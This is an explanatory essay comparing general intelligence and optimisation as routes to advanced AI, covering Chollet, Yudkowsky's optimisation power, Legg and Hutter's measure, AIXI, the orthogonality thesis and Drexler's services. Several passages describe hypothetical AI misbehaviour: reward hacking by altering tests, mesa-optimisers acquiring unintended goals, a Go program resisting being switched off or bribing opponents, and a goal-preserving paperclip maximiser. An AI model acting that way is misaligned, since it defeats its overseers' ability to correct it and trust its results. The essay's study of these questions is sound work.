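# General intelligence and pure optimisation as routes to advanced AI

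## What "general intelligence" and "optimisation" mean, and how they came to be contrasted

General intelligence is the ability to learn and perform well across many kinds of task, including new ones. Optimisation is a process that makes outcomes that rank high on some objective far more likely than they would be by chance. Researchers have used both ideas to describe what a powerful artificial intelligence would be, and they disagree about whether the two are equivalent.

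Two imaginary systems, an explainer and a pursuer, illustrate the disagreement. The explainer can explain almost everything that people have written down, such as how a vaccine works, why a bridge collapsed or where a proof goes wrong. It does nothing between questions. The pursuer works to bring about one outcome, such as a higher share price for some company, and when one path is blocked it finds another. The disagreement is over whether a good enough explainer must also be a pursuer. If it must, anyone who builds a very capable AI has built something that pushes the world towards some outcome, and safety depends largely on which outcome that is. If not, engineers can choose how strongly a system pursues outcomes.

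### General intelligence

AI researchers have never agreed on what intelligence is. Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, defined AI in 1968 as making machines perform tasks that require intelligence when humans do them. John McCarthy, another founder, cared more about machines that could handle tasks they had never seen and that nobody had prepared them for. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet (2019) describes both traditions and sides with McCarthy. He argues that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence in a machine, because developers can give it any amount of skill with enough built-in knowledge or training data. A person who plays strong chess must have used some general ability to learn it, since nobody is born knowing chess, but a chess program may play just as well without any such ability.

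His definition therefore measures how efficiently a system acquires skill. It accounts for the system's priors (its built-in knowledge), its experience (the practice it gets) and how far the test situations differ from anything it has practised on. If two systems start with similar priors and get a similar amount of practice on tasks not known in advance, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent.

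Chollet formalises this as a loop. A task produces situations, such as chess positions, and has a scoring function that gives each response a number. The intelligent system produces a "skill program", which generates the responses. During training, the system receives feedback and writes a new skill program at each step. An evaluation then runs the last skill program, without further changes, on new situations, and its average score is the skill acquired.

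Nothing in this setup refers to steering the world. Chollet assumes that the system aims to produce high-scoring programs, and says he does not try to model why it should. A machine that solved whatever unfamiliar puzzle it was given, and then stopped, could score very well. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, by contrast, include goals in their definition. Drawing on some 70 earlier definitions, they summarised intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and also turned this summary into a formal measure.

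*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a review of rival definitions of artificial general intelligence, also finds that Chollet's definition does not depend on whether a system sets its own goals, and leaves open whether doing tasks on request is enough. The explainer could therefore reasonably count as generally intelligent under Chollet's definition, but a definition cannot show that anyone could build such a system, or that it would stay an explainer as it improved. A sceptic can also point out that programs that do well on the scoring function in unfamiliar situations are very rare among all possible programs, so some process has to find them.

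### Optimisation, measured in bits

In this debate, optimisation means finding rare things. The usual account comes from *Optimization*, a blog post by Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), an AI theorist at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. His first example is a Toyota Corolla, which contains very roughly 10²⁹ atoms. Almost none of the possible arrangements of those atoms is a car, and most of the arrangements that do run are worse than a Corolla from a driver's point of view. Shuffling the parts of the air conditioner, for example, usually leaves a car without air conditioning. Whoever produced the Corolla therefore found an arrangement that belongs to a very small fraction of the possibilities.

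Optimisation power measures how small the target was. List the possible outcomes and rank them by the objective. Count the outcomes at least as good as the one that actually came about, and divide by the total. That fraction is the chance that a random pick would do as well. Turn it upside down and take the logarithm to base 2:

optimisation power in bits = log₂ (all possible outcomes ÷ outcomes at least as good as the one reached)

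If a lock has 1,024 settings and only one opens it, a random setting works once in 1,024 tries. Since 1,024 is 2 multiplied by itself ten times, a process that opens the lock has exerted 10 bits of optimisation. If four settings open it, a random setting works once in 256 tries, and opening the lock takes 8 bits. Each additional bit halves the size of the target, so a one-in-a-million result, at about 20 bits, is roughly a thousand times rarer than a 10-bit result, not twice as rare.

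The lock is an easy case because everyone agrees on what a random try would be. *How to measure optimisation power*, a later post on the forum LessWrong, discusses what "a million random tries" could mean in general. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* instead uses a default distribution, which can represent what one would expect if the agent did not act. The number of bits depends on that baseline and on the ranking, so someone could inflate it by choosing the ranking after seeing the outcome. For example, after 30 coin flips, anyone could claim that a hidden mind wanted the exact sequence that came up, and credit it with 30 bits.

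In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Yudkowsky argues that attributing a goal to a system is justified only if naming the goal, and how good the system is at achieving it, lets an observer describe or predict events more briefly than any other description would. A coin that always lands heads fails this test, because "it always lands heads" already covers the facts. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, passes because an opponent can predict that it will win far more easily than which moves it will make. The same idea gives a working definition of a goal-directed system as one whose behaviour an observer predicts best by assuming that it picks actions to bring about certain outcomes.

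Power in this sense ignores time and resources, so a method can rank as the most powerful even if it would be strange to call it the most intelligent. Suppose a machine opens the lock by trying all 1,024 settings, while a locksmith feels for the right one and needs three attempts. Both have exerted 10 bits of optimisation power. A reader of the original post concluded that, if nobody counts time, evaluations or resources, the "best" optimiser is usually an exhaustive search, which tries every option and keeps the one that works best.

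Yudkowsky's example was natural selection, which has produced things that human engineers still cannot build, such as butterflies. But it took billions of years and a planet's worth of organisms to do so, and he calls it stupid by human standards. In *Optimization*, he proposed measuring a system's optimisation power and dividing it by the resources used: "Intelligence, in other words, is efficient optimization." The following month he added "cross-domain" to the formula, so that power in one arbitrary field would not count as intelligence.

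Robin Hanson, an economist who argued with Yudkowsky about AI at the time, objected that dividing by resources made little sense and that economists would write a production function, which relates a system's output to all its inputs. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), Yudkowsky conceded that the division was "handwaving". If one mind gets 40 bits from a trillion computing operations and another gets 80 bits from two trillion, their ratios are the same. Yet an 80-bit target is about a trillion times rarer than a 40-bit one, and he thought the second mind was probably much better designed. He was willing to accept a partial ranking, in which one mind ranks above another if it does better with the same resources.

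A reader named Toby raised a harder case in the comments. If a machine is asked for ten million binary digits that are all the same, only two strings qualify, all zeros and all ones, so success counts as 9,999,999 bits of optimisation. If it is asked for ten million digits that play as a pleasant song, far more strings qualify, so success counts as fewer bits, although writing the song is plainly the greater achievement. Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks trivial only to someone who already sees the short program that solves it. A searcher who guessed at random and learned only whether each guess passed would find the uniform string harder to produce than the song. Yudkowsky is right, but this means that bits measure how rare a result is, which is often a bad guide to how much thought it took.

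Yudkowsky's definition is closer to Chollet's than the vocabulary suggests, because both compare what a system achieves with what went into it. As an alternative to counting resources, Yudkowsky suggests counting how much earlier optimisation went into making the system, which resembles Chollet's allowance for priors. They differ over what counts as achievement, which for Chollet is skill at tasks that have their own scoring function and for Yudkowsky is an outcome in the world that ranks high in the system's own order of preference.

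### Training a model, and what the trained model does

Language models complicate this contrast, because an optimisation process produces every one of them. A language model is a very large collection of adjustable numbers, called weights, that turns a piece of text into probabilities for what comes next. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model reads passages of text and assigns a probability to each possible next word or fragment of a word. A training algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual continuation more likely, and repeats this over trillions of fragments. Since people wrote most of the text, pretraining is largely imitative learning, in which the model gains skill by learning to produce what humans would produce in the same situation.

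Reinforcement learning (RL) usually comes afterwards. The model attempts a task, a scorer gives the attempt a number called the reward, and the training algorithm changes the weights to make highly rewarded behaviour more likely. The scorer may be a person or a second model trained to predict people's judgements. In RL from verifiable rewards (RLVR), it is an automatic check, such as running the model's code against a set of tests. Because RL needs no human example to copy, it can find methods that nobody demonstrated. Some of these are reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend, such as by altering the tests instead of fixing the code.

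In training, reward is only a number that determines how the model's weights change, not something the model receives and enjoys. The model may or may not come to represent that number and aim at it.

People often confuse the optimisation that trains a model with any optimisation the finished model carries out when someone uses it. Very few settings of the weights predict text well, and training finds one of them, so it exerts a great deal of optimisation power. The finished model may or may not optimise anything itself. Engineers worked hard to find one of the few designs that would work as well as a Toyota Corolla, but the car does not search for anything. Deep Blue does search when it runs. As Yudkowsky points out, its programmers did their work once, but the machine still has to look for good moves in every game it plays.

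A learned optimiser, or mesa-optimiser, is a trained model that itself searches for outputs that score highly on an objective represented inside it. Its objective may differ from the one used to train it. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) imagines an AI whose makers train it to make humans smile, but which acquires a goal that tiny smiley faces tiled across the solar system would satisfy. Knowing how today's models were trained is not enough to determine how far they search afresh for each answer (direct optimisation) and how far they apply a mapping learned from many solved cases (amortised optimisation).

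Chollet makes a similar distinction in different terms. He calls the training algorithm the "intelligent system" and the trained network a skill program, the product of intelligence. He thinks people who call a chess program intelligent mistake the product for the process. The distinction is less clear for a language model that learns a new task from a few examples in its prompt, because the trained network is then acquiring some skill itself.

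The fact that optimisation produced a model does not show that the model has goals, since optimisation also produced the Corolla, which has none. A model trained only to predict text could still have goals, because people with plans wrote much of that text, and predicting what a strategist will write next might require something like strategy inside the model.

### How the contrast arose

In the early 2000s, the people who talked about general intelligence were often the ones who worried about powerful AI. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) used the human mind as its model. It described general intelligence as a large system of specialised, interdependent processes arranged in five levels, from code up through the senses, concepts and thoughts to deliberation.

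In *Essentials of general intelligence*, a chapter in the same book, the AI developer Peter Voss (2002) defined general intelligence as the ability to learn anything, in principle. He contrasted it with specialised techniques such as speech recognition, expert systems, and search and optimisation algorithms. His contrast between general intelligence and optimisation differs from the one writers argue about now, because he meant optimisation as a narrow tool for one kind of problem. His general intelligence would also do more than explain things, because he required it to direct its learning towards goals, whether its designers built them in, someone supplied them from outside or the system generated them itself.

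By May 2004 Yudkowsky's vocabulary had changed. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* he warned readers that "Artificial Intelligence" was a misleading term for what he hoped to build and that "Friendly Really Powerful Optimization Process" would be more accurate, though he kept using the old term.

Yudkowsky explained the change four years later in *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), though he cautioned that he was no longer sure of the order of events or even the years. While writing the 2002 paper, he had thought in terms of two things: human intelligence, which could look ahead, and the blind natural selection that produced it. When Emil Gilliam, who read the draft, remarked that his picture of AI closely resembled his picture of a human mind, Yudkowsky replied that a completely alien design would probably be too hard for engineers to create.

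A science-fiction story changed his mind. It involved something like the Outcome Pump, a device he describes in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, which manipulates time to make a chosen outcome more likely. The device neither thinks nor evolves. If the outcome has to happen, whatever leads to it has to happen too. He wrote that one sees a dichotomy with two cases, but has to generalise with three. Human minds, natural selection and the imaginary device were alike in that each "squeezes the future into a narrow region of the possible".

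The new description did not attribute wants to an AI. Talk of an AI's "goals" had encouraged people to think that a clever enough system would reflect on them, or notice that they were not what its programmers had meant, which nobody expects of an Outcome Pump. Yudkowsky later concluded that the AI he had designed in 1997 would have wiped out humanity and turned everything within reach into generic tools, such as computers with no programs to run. In *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* (2008), he drew all possible minds as a region inside a larger space of optimisation processes, with early natural selection near the bottom.

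The argument relies heavily on the Outcome Pump, which is imaginary. It shows that strong steering without thought is conceivable, but it is not evidence that every system with broad understanding must steer, as readers quickly noticed. One, posting as Roko, objected that not everything that deserves to be called a mind is an optimisation process, and gave his own mind as an example. Another reader answered that Roko's mind surely did try to direct the future into the states he preferred. Roko accepted that, but distinguished an agent that sometimes brings about what it prefers from one that gives every outcome a numerical value and always picks the action with the highest expected value. He offered a toy program that switches the world between state A and state B forever, and said that it maximised nothing. The reply was that the program does maximise something if alternation is given a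 value of 1 and everything else 0.

Roko answered that every agent trivially maximises something if one may assign values to whole histories. The claim that minds are optimisers is then true, but it can't be used to predict what any particular mind will do. Yudkowsky maintained that "the insight is the insight", while granting that humans are not maximisers in that strict sense and that not everything inside a mind proceeds by optimisation.

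### Four positions

Writers divide roughly four ways on whether an AI that can explain things well must also pursue goals. Some hold that intelligence is optimisation, so whatever makes a system broadly capable also makes it good at steering the future, and there is only one route to powerful AI. Others hold that an AI can understand broadly without pursuing goals, which would let engineers build non-agentic AI that only predicts, explains or answers questions. A third group describes AI as a mixture of search and learned answers, and thinks the balance between them, which varies between systems, determines how much each system behaves like an optimiser. A fourth group thinks that imitation of humans comes first and can take AI a long way, but that optimisation must follow if AI is to go well beyond what humans can do.

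## The view that intelligence is optimisation, so there is only one route

People who think that intelligence is optimisation usually start from how rare successful plans are. Suppose a job takes 20 steps, with 8 options at each step. That makes 8²⁰ possible plans, or about a billion billion. If a million of those plans would work, a random plan succeeds about once in a trillion tries, which is roughly 40 bits on Yudkowsky's scale of optimisation power. A system that does the job once may have been lucky. If it keeps succeeding, even after someone has moved the obstacles, luck is no longer a sensible explanation, and something must be picking out the plans that work.

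On this view, advanced intelligence requires consequentialism, which in this debate means choosing actions by their predicted effects, not the ethical theory of the same name. This applies whether the builders call their system an agent, an assistant or a tool. A system built to explain things can perhaps rely on stored knowledge when people ask it why a bridge collapsed. But if someone asks it for a drug against a disease that nobody can yet cure, very few molecules will work, and finding one takes the same kind of selection that a goal-pursuing system uses to raise a share price.

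The argument leaves open whether the selection happens while the system runs or beforehand, as with the Corolla. It is strongest for problems that are new in every important respect, because nobody can have worked out the answers in advance.

In a 2023 essay, *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, the alignment researcher Thane Ruthenis attributes a strong form of the view to Yudkowsky, his colleague Nate Soares and the researcher John Wentworth. He says they think nobody can remove consequentialism from a generally intelligent AI and keep its abilities, just as nobody could build an AI that drives red cars but not blue ones. Ruthenis agrees with them but does not claim to speak for them, and his reasons may differ from theirs.

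### Legg and Hutter's measure

Legg and Hutter (2007) gave the view its best-known formal version in *Universal Intelligence*. They wanted a numerical measure of how well an agent, whether a person, a dog or a program, achieves goals in a wide range of environments.

In their setup, the agent and its environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward from 0 to 1, and the agent replies with an action. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one head every time, which wins half the rounds. An intelligent player who noticed that the coins were biased might change the guess.

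Reward represents the agent's goal. An agent with a particular goal built in could have only that one, and explaining a goal in words would work only for agents that understand language. So Legg and Hutter gave every agent the same fixed aim, to collect as much reward as possible, and let the environment determine what earns it, much as a trainer does for a dog.

They call their measure universal intelligence:

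Υ(π) = the sum, over all environments μ, of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

π is the agent, a rule that turns everything that has happened so far into probabilities for the next action. Each μ is an environment, and the sum covers every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose total reward never goes above 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. Researchers often discount later rewards instead of capping the total, but a discount of 5% per turn leaves an agent little reason to plan more than about 20 turns ahead, and Legg and Hutter did not want to build in such a limit.

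K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short loop can print it. A long record of coin flips almost always has high complexity, because it has no pattern that would let a much shorter program reproduce it. The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with every additional bit, so simple environments count for much more than complex ones.

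The weights are a form of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Most people who have to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10. A more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next, but 58 would be wrong on an IQ test. Legg and Hutter wanted agents to gain on average from preferring the simpler explanation.

A toy case with only three environments shows how the formula works:

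| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 bit | 1/2 | 1 | 0.6 |
| B | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| C | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Weighted total | | | 0.5 | 0.525 |

The specialist collects all the reward in environment A and none elsewhere, so it scores 1/2 × 1 = 0.5. The generalist collects 0.6 in every environment, so it scores 0.6 × (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8) = 0.525. If the specialist excelled in C instead of A, it would score only 0.125. Deep Blue is similar to a specialist in C, because it only plays chess, which is a fairly complex environment. Legg and Hutter rank it below a very crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations, takes the best-looking action nine times out of ten and otherwise acts at random.

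The ranking can change with the weights. K depends on the programming language used for the descriptions. Switching languages adds at most a fixed number of bits, but that can be enough to reorder two agents. If another language made the three complexities 1, 3 and 4 bits, the specialist would win by 0.5 to 0.4125. Legg and Hutter acknowledge the problem but expect it to matter little for very capable agents. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging decisions across many environments but rejects using Occam's razor to justify the weights.

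An agent also scores higher if it plans. Legg and Hutter imagine a playground slide, where an agent gets a small reward for each turn it rests at the bottom. Climbing earns nothing, but sliding down on the next turn earns 16 times the reward for resting. An agent that looks only one turn ahead stays at the bottom, apart from occasional random climbs, while one that adds up the rewards from the next two turns chooses to climb.

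In this sense, an agent is general if it is good at many optimisation problems. An agent that understood everything but never used its knowledge to get reward would score poorly. Legg and Hutter leave efficiency out of the definition, whereas Yudkowsky wanted to divide by the resources used. They point out that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would call it more intelligent than the human just because its brain was smaller.

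### AIXI, the ideal agent

Hutter had already described the agent that gets the highest possible score. He proposed it, under the name AIXI, in 2000, according to *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026), which compares several rival definitions. On each turn AIXI does the following:

1. It considers every computable environment, and gives each one a starting probability in proportion to its weight, 2^(−K(μ)).
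2. It checks each environment against everything that has happened so far. Environments that made this history likely gain probability, and the others lose it.
3. For each action it could take now, it works through every way the future could unfold, including its own later choices.
4. It multiplies the reward in each future by that future's probability, adds up the results and takes the action with the highest total.

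If AIXI's observations rule out A in the example of the three toy environments, the weights of 1/4 for B and 1/8 for C become probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. Going left would earn 0.3 in B and 0.9 in C, and going right would earn 0.6 in B and nothing in C. The expected reward is 0.5 for left and 0.4 for right, so AIXI goes left, although right is better in B, the more probable environment.

No computer can run AIXI. An environment's complexity is the length of the shortest program that describes it, so finding it requires ruling out every shorter program. Some of those programs may run for ever, and no general method can tell which ones will stop. Legg and Hutter add that the calculation would be hopeless even if complexity were computable. With only two possible actions and two possible perceptions per turn, looking 20 turns ahead means considering about a trillion futures. Their measure of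 intelligence cannot be computed either, and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) calls it unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly.

AIXI's top score is less surprising than it sounds, because Legg and Hutter derived the measure from an earlier ranking that Hutter had built to reflect AIXI's equations. Hutter's theorem that AIXI's performance converges to the best possible in any environment where a general agent could achieve this is more informative. It implies that one procedure for maximising reward can, in principle, master prediction, classification and many kinds of game without a separate component for understanding.

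AIXI's design does, however, allow understanding without the pursuit of a goal. The prediction in its first two steps can run without the choice of action in the last two. Researchers call this ideal form of prediction Solomonoff induction. Legg and Hutter treat it as the passive counterpart of AIXI, but they prefer tests in which an agent has to act, because success in the real world requires one to be "more than an insightful spectator". Their preference is reasonable, but it concerns what to measure, not whether a system can understand without pursuing a goal.

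### Why Ruthenis thinks goals cannot come out

AIXI has unlimited computing power, which real systems lack. Ruthenis argues that a system with limited resources cannot be general unless it reasons towards goals, and that nobody can remove that reasoning afterwards.

Ruthenis starts by describing what he thinks a system without general intelligence looks like. If a language model is told that the made-up word "vulpnftj" stands for −1 and is asked for 3 plus vulpnftj, it answers 2, although it has almost certainly never seen the word used as a variable. He suggests that it has a ready-made module for arithmetic with named quantities, and slots the new name into it. In 2023 he believed that language models did everything this way, using a tree of modules that went up to "do mathematical reasoning" and "do philosophy". He thought that training had built all the modules, and that the finished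 model could fill them in but not make new ones.

Ruthenis argues that a general reasoner invents new methods. The world is too large for any mind in it to represent in full, so a mind has to work with summaries, such as a market instead of a mass of traders. Each new level of summary has its own rules, which nobody knows beforehand. A mind that can handle any of these levels must therefore be able to invent methods as it goes. Because a method has to be for some purpose, every step of general reasoning takes an objective as an input. Ruthenis thinks a general mind can pursue almost any goal and need not keep the same one permanently, but it must always have one.

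If he is right, engineers can't make a general reasoner safe by removing parts of it. In a system that only uses ready-made modules, they could find the ones for deception and delete them. But a general reasoner could build a replacement that did the same job in a different way. To prevent that, the engineers would have to remove its ability to build modules, which is what made it general.

Ruthenis applies the same reasoning to an AI that does only mathematics. He argues that inventing a new field of mathematics requires mastering abstractions unlike any before, and that a system that can do this could also learn to scheme. He thinks an AI that can't do it is safe but of little use for research. He sees no middle ground because he thinks a system either has general intelligence or lacks it. He compares this to Turing-completeness, the property that lets a computer run any program, given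 enough time and memory. A machine that falls just short of Turing-completeness can't run every program, however fast it is.

A reader of the essay replied that the analogy supports a different conclusion. Very simple machines are already Turing-complete, so if intelligence has a similar threshold, AI systems may have crossed it long ago, perhaps with the neural networks of the mid-1990s. The reader added that people once expected planning, strategic games, language and art to need a core of general intelligence, and that engineers had managed each without finding such a core. When asked what he would expect to see if there were no threshold, Ruthenis said humans would find the world less comprehensible. An octopus, for example, might regularly succeed by methods no human could follow, whereas people always seem able to work out what an animal is doing and why. His answer is interesting but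 weak evidence, since people may overlook the animal behaviour they don't understand.

The larger gap in the argument is between having an objective for a step of reasoning and pursuing an outcome in the world. A request to prove a theorem supplies an objective, and the reasoning can stop once the proof is complete. At most, Ruthenis has shown that a general reasoner could pursue outcomes in the world if something directed it to. To conclude that such a system would be dangerous, he adds that training will give it desires of its own that only roughly match the training objective, and that it will reflect on them and reach unpredictable conclusions. That may well happen, but it is a prediction about what training produces and doesn't follow from the nature of general intelligence.

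### The orthogonality thesis

If intelligence is skill at reaching objectives, it doesn't seem to determine what those objectives are. AIXI, for example, works the same way whatever its reward is for. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the general claim, which he named the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is one it pursues because it helps with something else.

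In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong uses some odd cases to show that the thesis is false if read literally. An agent whose goal is to become much less intelligent will not stay intelligent for long. A goal that takes five planets' worth of material to write down would cripple any agent that had to consult it. Armstrong therefore defends a narrower version, in which highly intelligent agents can exist with almost any final goal, provided the goal is not too complex and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence.

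Armstrong also argues for the orthogonality thesis without relying on AIXI, which cannot exist. If no efficient real-world agent could have a certain goal, such as making ice cream, then a human society that badly wanted to design such an agent would fail even with a million years and enormous resources, and so would every course of evolution and every training scheme. Armstrong sees no reason to believe such strong claims. He also points to the range of goals among humans, who include saints, serial killers and conceptual artists. If engineers can build human-level AI, he expects that they could give it any goal that some human has had.

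Armstrong takes the thesis mainly as a warning that intelligence alone will not make an AI good, because any real AI will come from a particular team with particular methods and goals in mind. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, likewise distinguishes the claim that a clever AI with terrible goals is possible from the stronger claim needed to argue that such an AI is a serious danger. The possibility is well supported, at least for agents that have final goals, but the likelihood of bad goals depends on how people build AI.

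### Can a general intelligence question its goals?

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object that the usual argument for AI catastrophe uses the word "intelligence" in two senses. They reconstruct the argument from two premises, which together are supposed to show that AI could wipe out humanity. The first, which they call the singularity claim, is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is the orthogonality thesis.

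In the singularity claim, superintelligence means something like human intelligence, but far greater in nearly every field. Müller and Cannon call this general intelligence. In the orthogonality thesis, intelligence means finding good ways to reach a given goal. They call this instrumental intelligence and find it in Legg and Hutter's definition. They think each premise is true in its own sense of "intelligence", but the conclusion does not follow if the two senses differ.

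Müller and Cannon then try to repair the argument by using one sense of "intelligence" throughout. If both premises are about general intelligence, the orthogonality thesis becomes doubtful, because humans can ask whether their goals are worth having and sometimes change them as a result. A person brought up to count grains of sand could come to see it as a waste of a life, and Müller and Cannon see no reason a far more intelligent being could not do the same.

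The singularity claim faces a problem if both premises are about instrumental intelligence. Programs already play Go far better than any human, and they endanger nobody because they consider nothing beyond the board. A Go program would become dangerous only if it could think more widely and notice, for example, that it cannot win if someone switches it off, or that it could bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why a system that can think this widely would not also consider that some things matter more than winning at Go. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. A dangerous AI would have to think like the general, so it could also reconsider its objective.

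Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He agrees that a superintelligent AI could reflect on its goals, and thinks it sometimes would. But it needs a standard to decide whether another goal is better, and until it changes its goal, its only standard is its current goal. If an AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible considers preserving ecosystems instead, it will judge by which choice leads to more paperclips, and will usually keep the paperclip goal.

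There are exceptions, and Häggström gives one. A more powerful AI could threaten to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the paperclip maximiser switches to preserving ecosystems, and promise to make 10¹⁷ paperclips if it does. The maximiser would then give up its goal because doing so would lead to more paperclips. Häggström says he would struggle to name any aspect of intelligence that does not serve some goal.

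He also answers the question about the Go program. A superintelligent one could certainly consider the idea that killing all humans has negative utility. If "utility" means games won, it would reject the idea as false. If "utility" means pleasure minus suffering, it could accept the idea without changing its behaviour, because its only goal is to win at Go.

Häggström concedes that his reply fails if objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and discovering them compels the agent to act on them. He doubts that these disputed claims are all true, but does not rule it out. He also admits to "a bit of circularity", because his argument assumes that an AI can have a stable final goal such as maximising paperclips.

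Häggström's argument is stronger for machines that have a fixed final goal. Müller and Cannon show that a general intelligence could question its goals, and Häggström accepts this, but they don't show that it would end up with kinder ones. Human examples don't help them much, because people have many loosely held goals and can use one to criticise another, which a pure paperclip maximiser cannot do. Müller and Cannon warn that they may be wrong and that the stakes justify further work.

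Häggström's wider claim, that all intelligence is instrumental, is less secure. It is hard to refute because, as with Roko's toy program, one can always name a goal after the fact. But when people reconsider their lives, they often seem to be working out what they want, with no settled goal. Häggström puts this down to confusion and a lack of insight into their own final goals, "if we even have final goals". If humans have none, the only general intelligence anyone has studied closely is not the kind of optimiser his argument describes.

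Neither side defends the explainer, however. The general intelligence that Müller and Cannon describe still has goals and acts on them. It differs from Häggström's mainly in being willing to revise its goals.

### What a definition can settle

Legg and Hutter recognised that a definition in terms of goals leaves out an agent that might be intelligent "in an abstract sense" without having any objective to apply its intelligence to. They set this case aside because such intelligence would be unobservable and of no practical consequence. But people can observe the explainer's intelligence by asking it questions, and a correct diagnosis from it could save a life. One could fit the explainer into their framework by rewarding it for correct answers, and it might then score well wherever only answers matter, but its score would not show that it wanted reward or anything else.

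The measure also takes no account of how a system works internally. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up each reply in an enormous table. Legg and Hutter accept that a large enough table could get a very high score, and say that they do not care how a system works as long as it works well. Nobody could build such a table in practice, but in principle a machine could use one to score highly without searching, predicting consequences or optimising anything while it runs. Some process would still have had to do a great deal of work to fill in the table.

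Other researchers define intelligence without putting goals at the centre. Goertzel (2021), in *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, treats intelligence as open-ended and thinks no single number can capture it. He would measure an intelligent system by joy, growth and choice as well as by skill at achieving goals. Neither his list nor Legg and Hutter's formula is binding, and anyone may choose the definition that suits their work.

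Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence as success at reaching goals does not limit which machines engineers can build, so it cannot establish that there is only one route to powerful AI. Someone would have to show that a system without goals must fail at tasks that matter. Ruthenis's essay is one attempt to do this. Coherence theorems are another, and are meant to derive goal-directed behaviour from the need to avoid wasteful choices.

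## The view that an AI can understand broadly without pursuing goals

The case that an AI can understand broadly without pursuing goals can start with Solomonoff induction, the part of AIXI that predicts but does not act. Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, described it in 1964, decades before Hutter used it to define the AIXI agent.

### Solomonoff induction, and where a goal comes in

Solomonoff induction predicts what comes next in a sequence. It treats every computer program that could have produced the data so far as a possible explanation and, like AIXI, halves the weight for each additional bit of length. The programs that fit the data then vote:

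probability that the next digit is 0 = weight of the fitting programs that print 0 next ÷ weight of all the fitting programs

Suppose the data so far are 0101 and there are only three programs. A 2-bit program prints only zeros and has a weight of 1/4. A 3-bit program alternates between 0 and 1 and has a weight of 1/8. A 6-bit program prints 0101 and then only ones, and has a weight of 1/64. The program that prints zeros drops out at the second digit. The alternating program has eight times the weight of the other remaining program, so the probability that the next digit is 0 is 8/9. If the next digit is 1, the alternating program drops out too.

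Solomonoff proved that this method's total error is finite, even on an endless sequence, if a computer could calculate the sequence's true probabilities. If the shortest description of those probabilities takes K bits, the expected squared errors add up to no more than about 0.35 × K, apart from a constant that depends on the programming language. The errors must therefore shrink towards zero. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, add that no other method makes fewer mistakes on average over all computable environments. People can write almost any body of knowledge as a string of digits, including hospital records and telescope readings, so a predictor this good would have to capture whatever information about disease or planetary motion the data contain.

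Hutter got AIXI by adding a reward to a predictor, along with a rule for choosing the action with the highest expected reward. Suppose a predictor has learned how a building with a sliding roof behaves. It gives a 70% chance of a wet floor if the roof stays open and 2% if it closes. On its own, the predictor only makes these forecasts and doesn't move the roof. If someone adds a reward of 1 for a dry floor and a rule for choosing actions, the system closes the roof, because the expected reward is 0.98 with the roof closed and 0.30 with it open. If the reward is for a wet floor instead, the system opens the roof. Its beliefs about the roof and the rain are the same in both cases.

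This shows that complete understanding doesn't logically require a goal, but not that anyone could build such a predictor, since Solomonoff induction, like AIXI, is uncomputable. Ruthenis's argument was about minds with limited resources, which have to decide what to think about, and an ideal predictor doesn't have to because it considers every program.

Genewein and colleagues give some reason to think that understanding could remain separate from goal pursuit in practice. They cite recent theoretical work suggesting that the predictor could account for most of AIXI's ability, with planning a smaller addition, and they describe pretraining on internet text as a limited approximation of universal prediction. They call these arguments incomplete and inconclusive, but they accept that high cognitive ability without agency is possible in theory. The group includes Legg and Hutter, even though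 their own measure defines intelligence by success at reaching goals.

### General ability from many limited services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), by the engineer K. Eric Drexler, proposes a way to get general ability without a general agent. Drexler starts from how people develop AI, which they mostly do by building systems for particular tasks, such as translation or protein design. He calls these systems services, and each one takes a request, works on it with limited time and resources, and delivers a result. He argues that the whole collection of services has general intelligence, because some of them develop new ones.

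If a hospital needed a translator for a language that no existing service covers, development services would collect recordings, then train and test a model. The collection of services as a whole would have learned to do something new, which is what general intelligence requires, but no single system in it would have pursued a goal beyond its own task. The same arrangement could speed up AI research, because services could improve the tools that build other services without any system rewriting itself.

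Drexler would allow optimisation, and even agents. A service that designs molecules may search very hard for one that binds to a given protein, and a service that drives a car has to plan and act. But he denied that performing such tasks well amounts to having a long-term plan for the world. So he could agree with those who equate intelligence with optimisation that finding a new drug takes many bits of optimisation, and still reject their conclusion.

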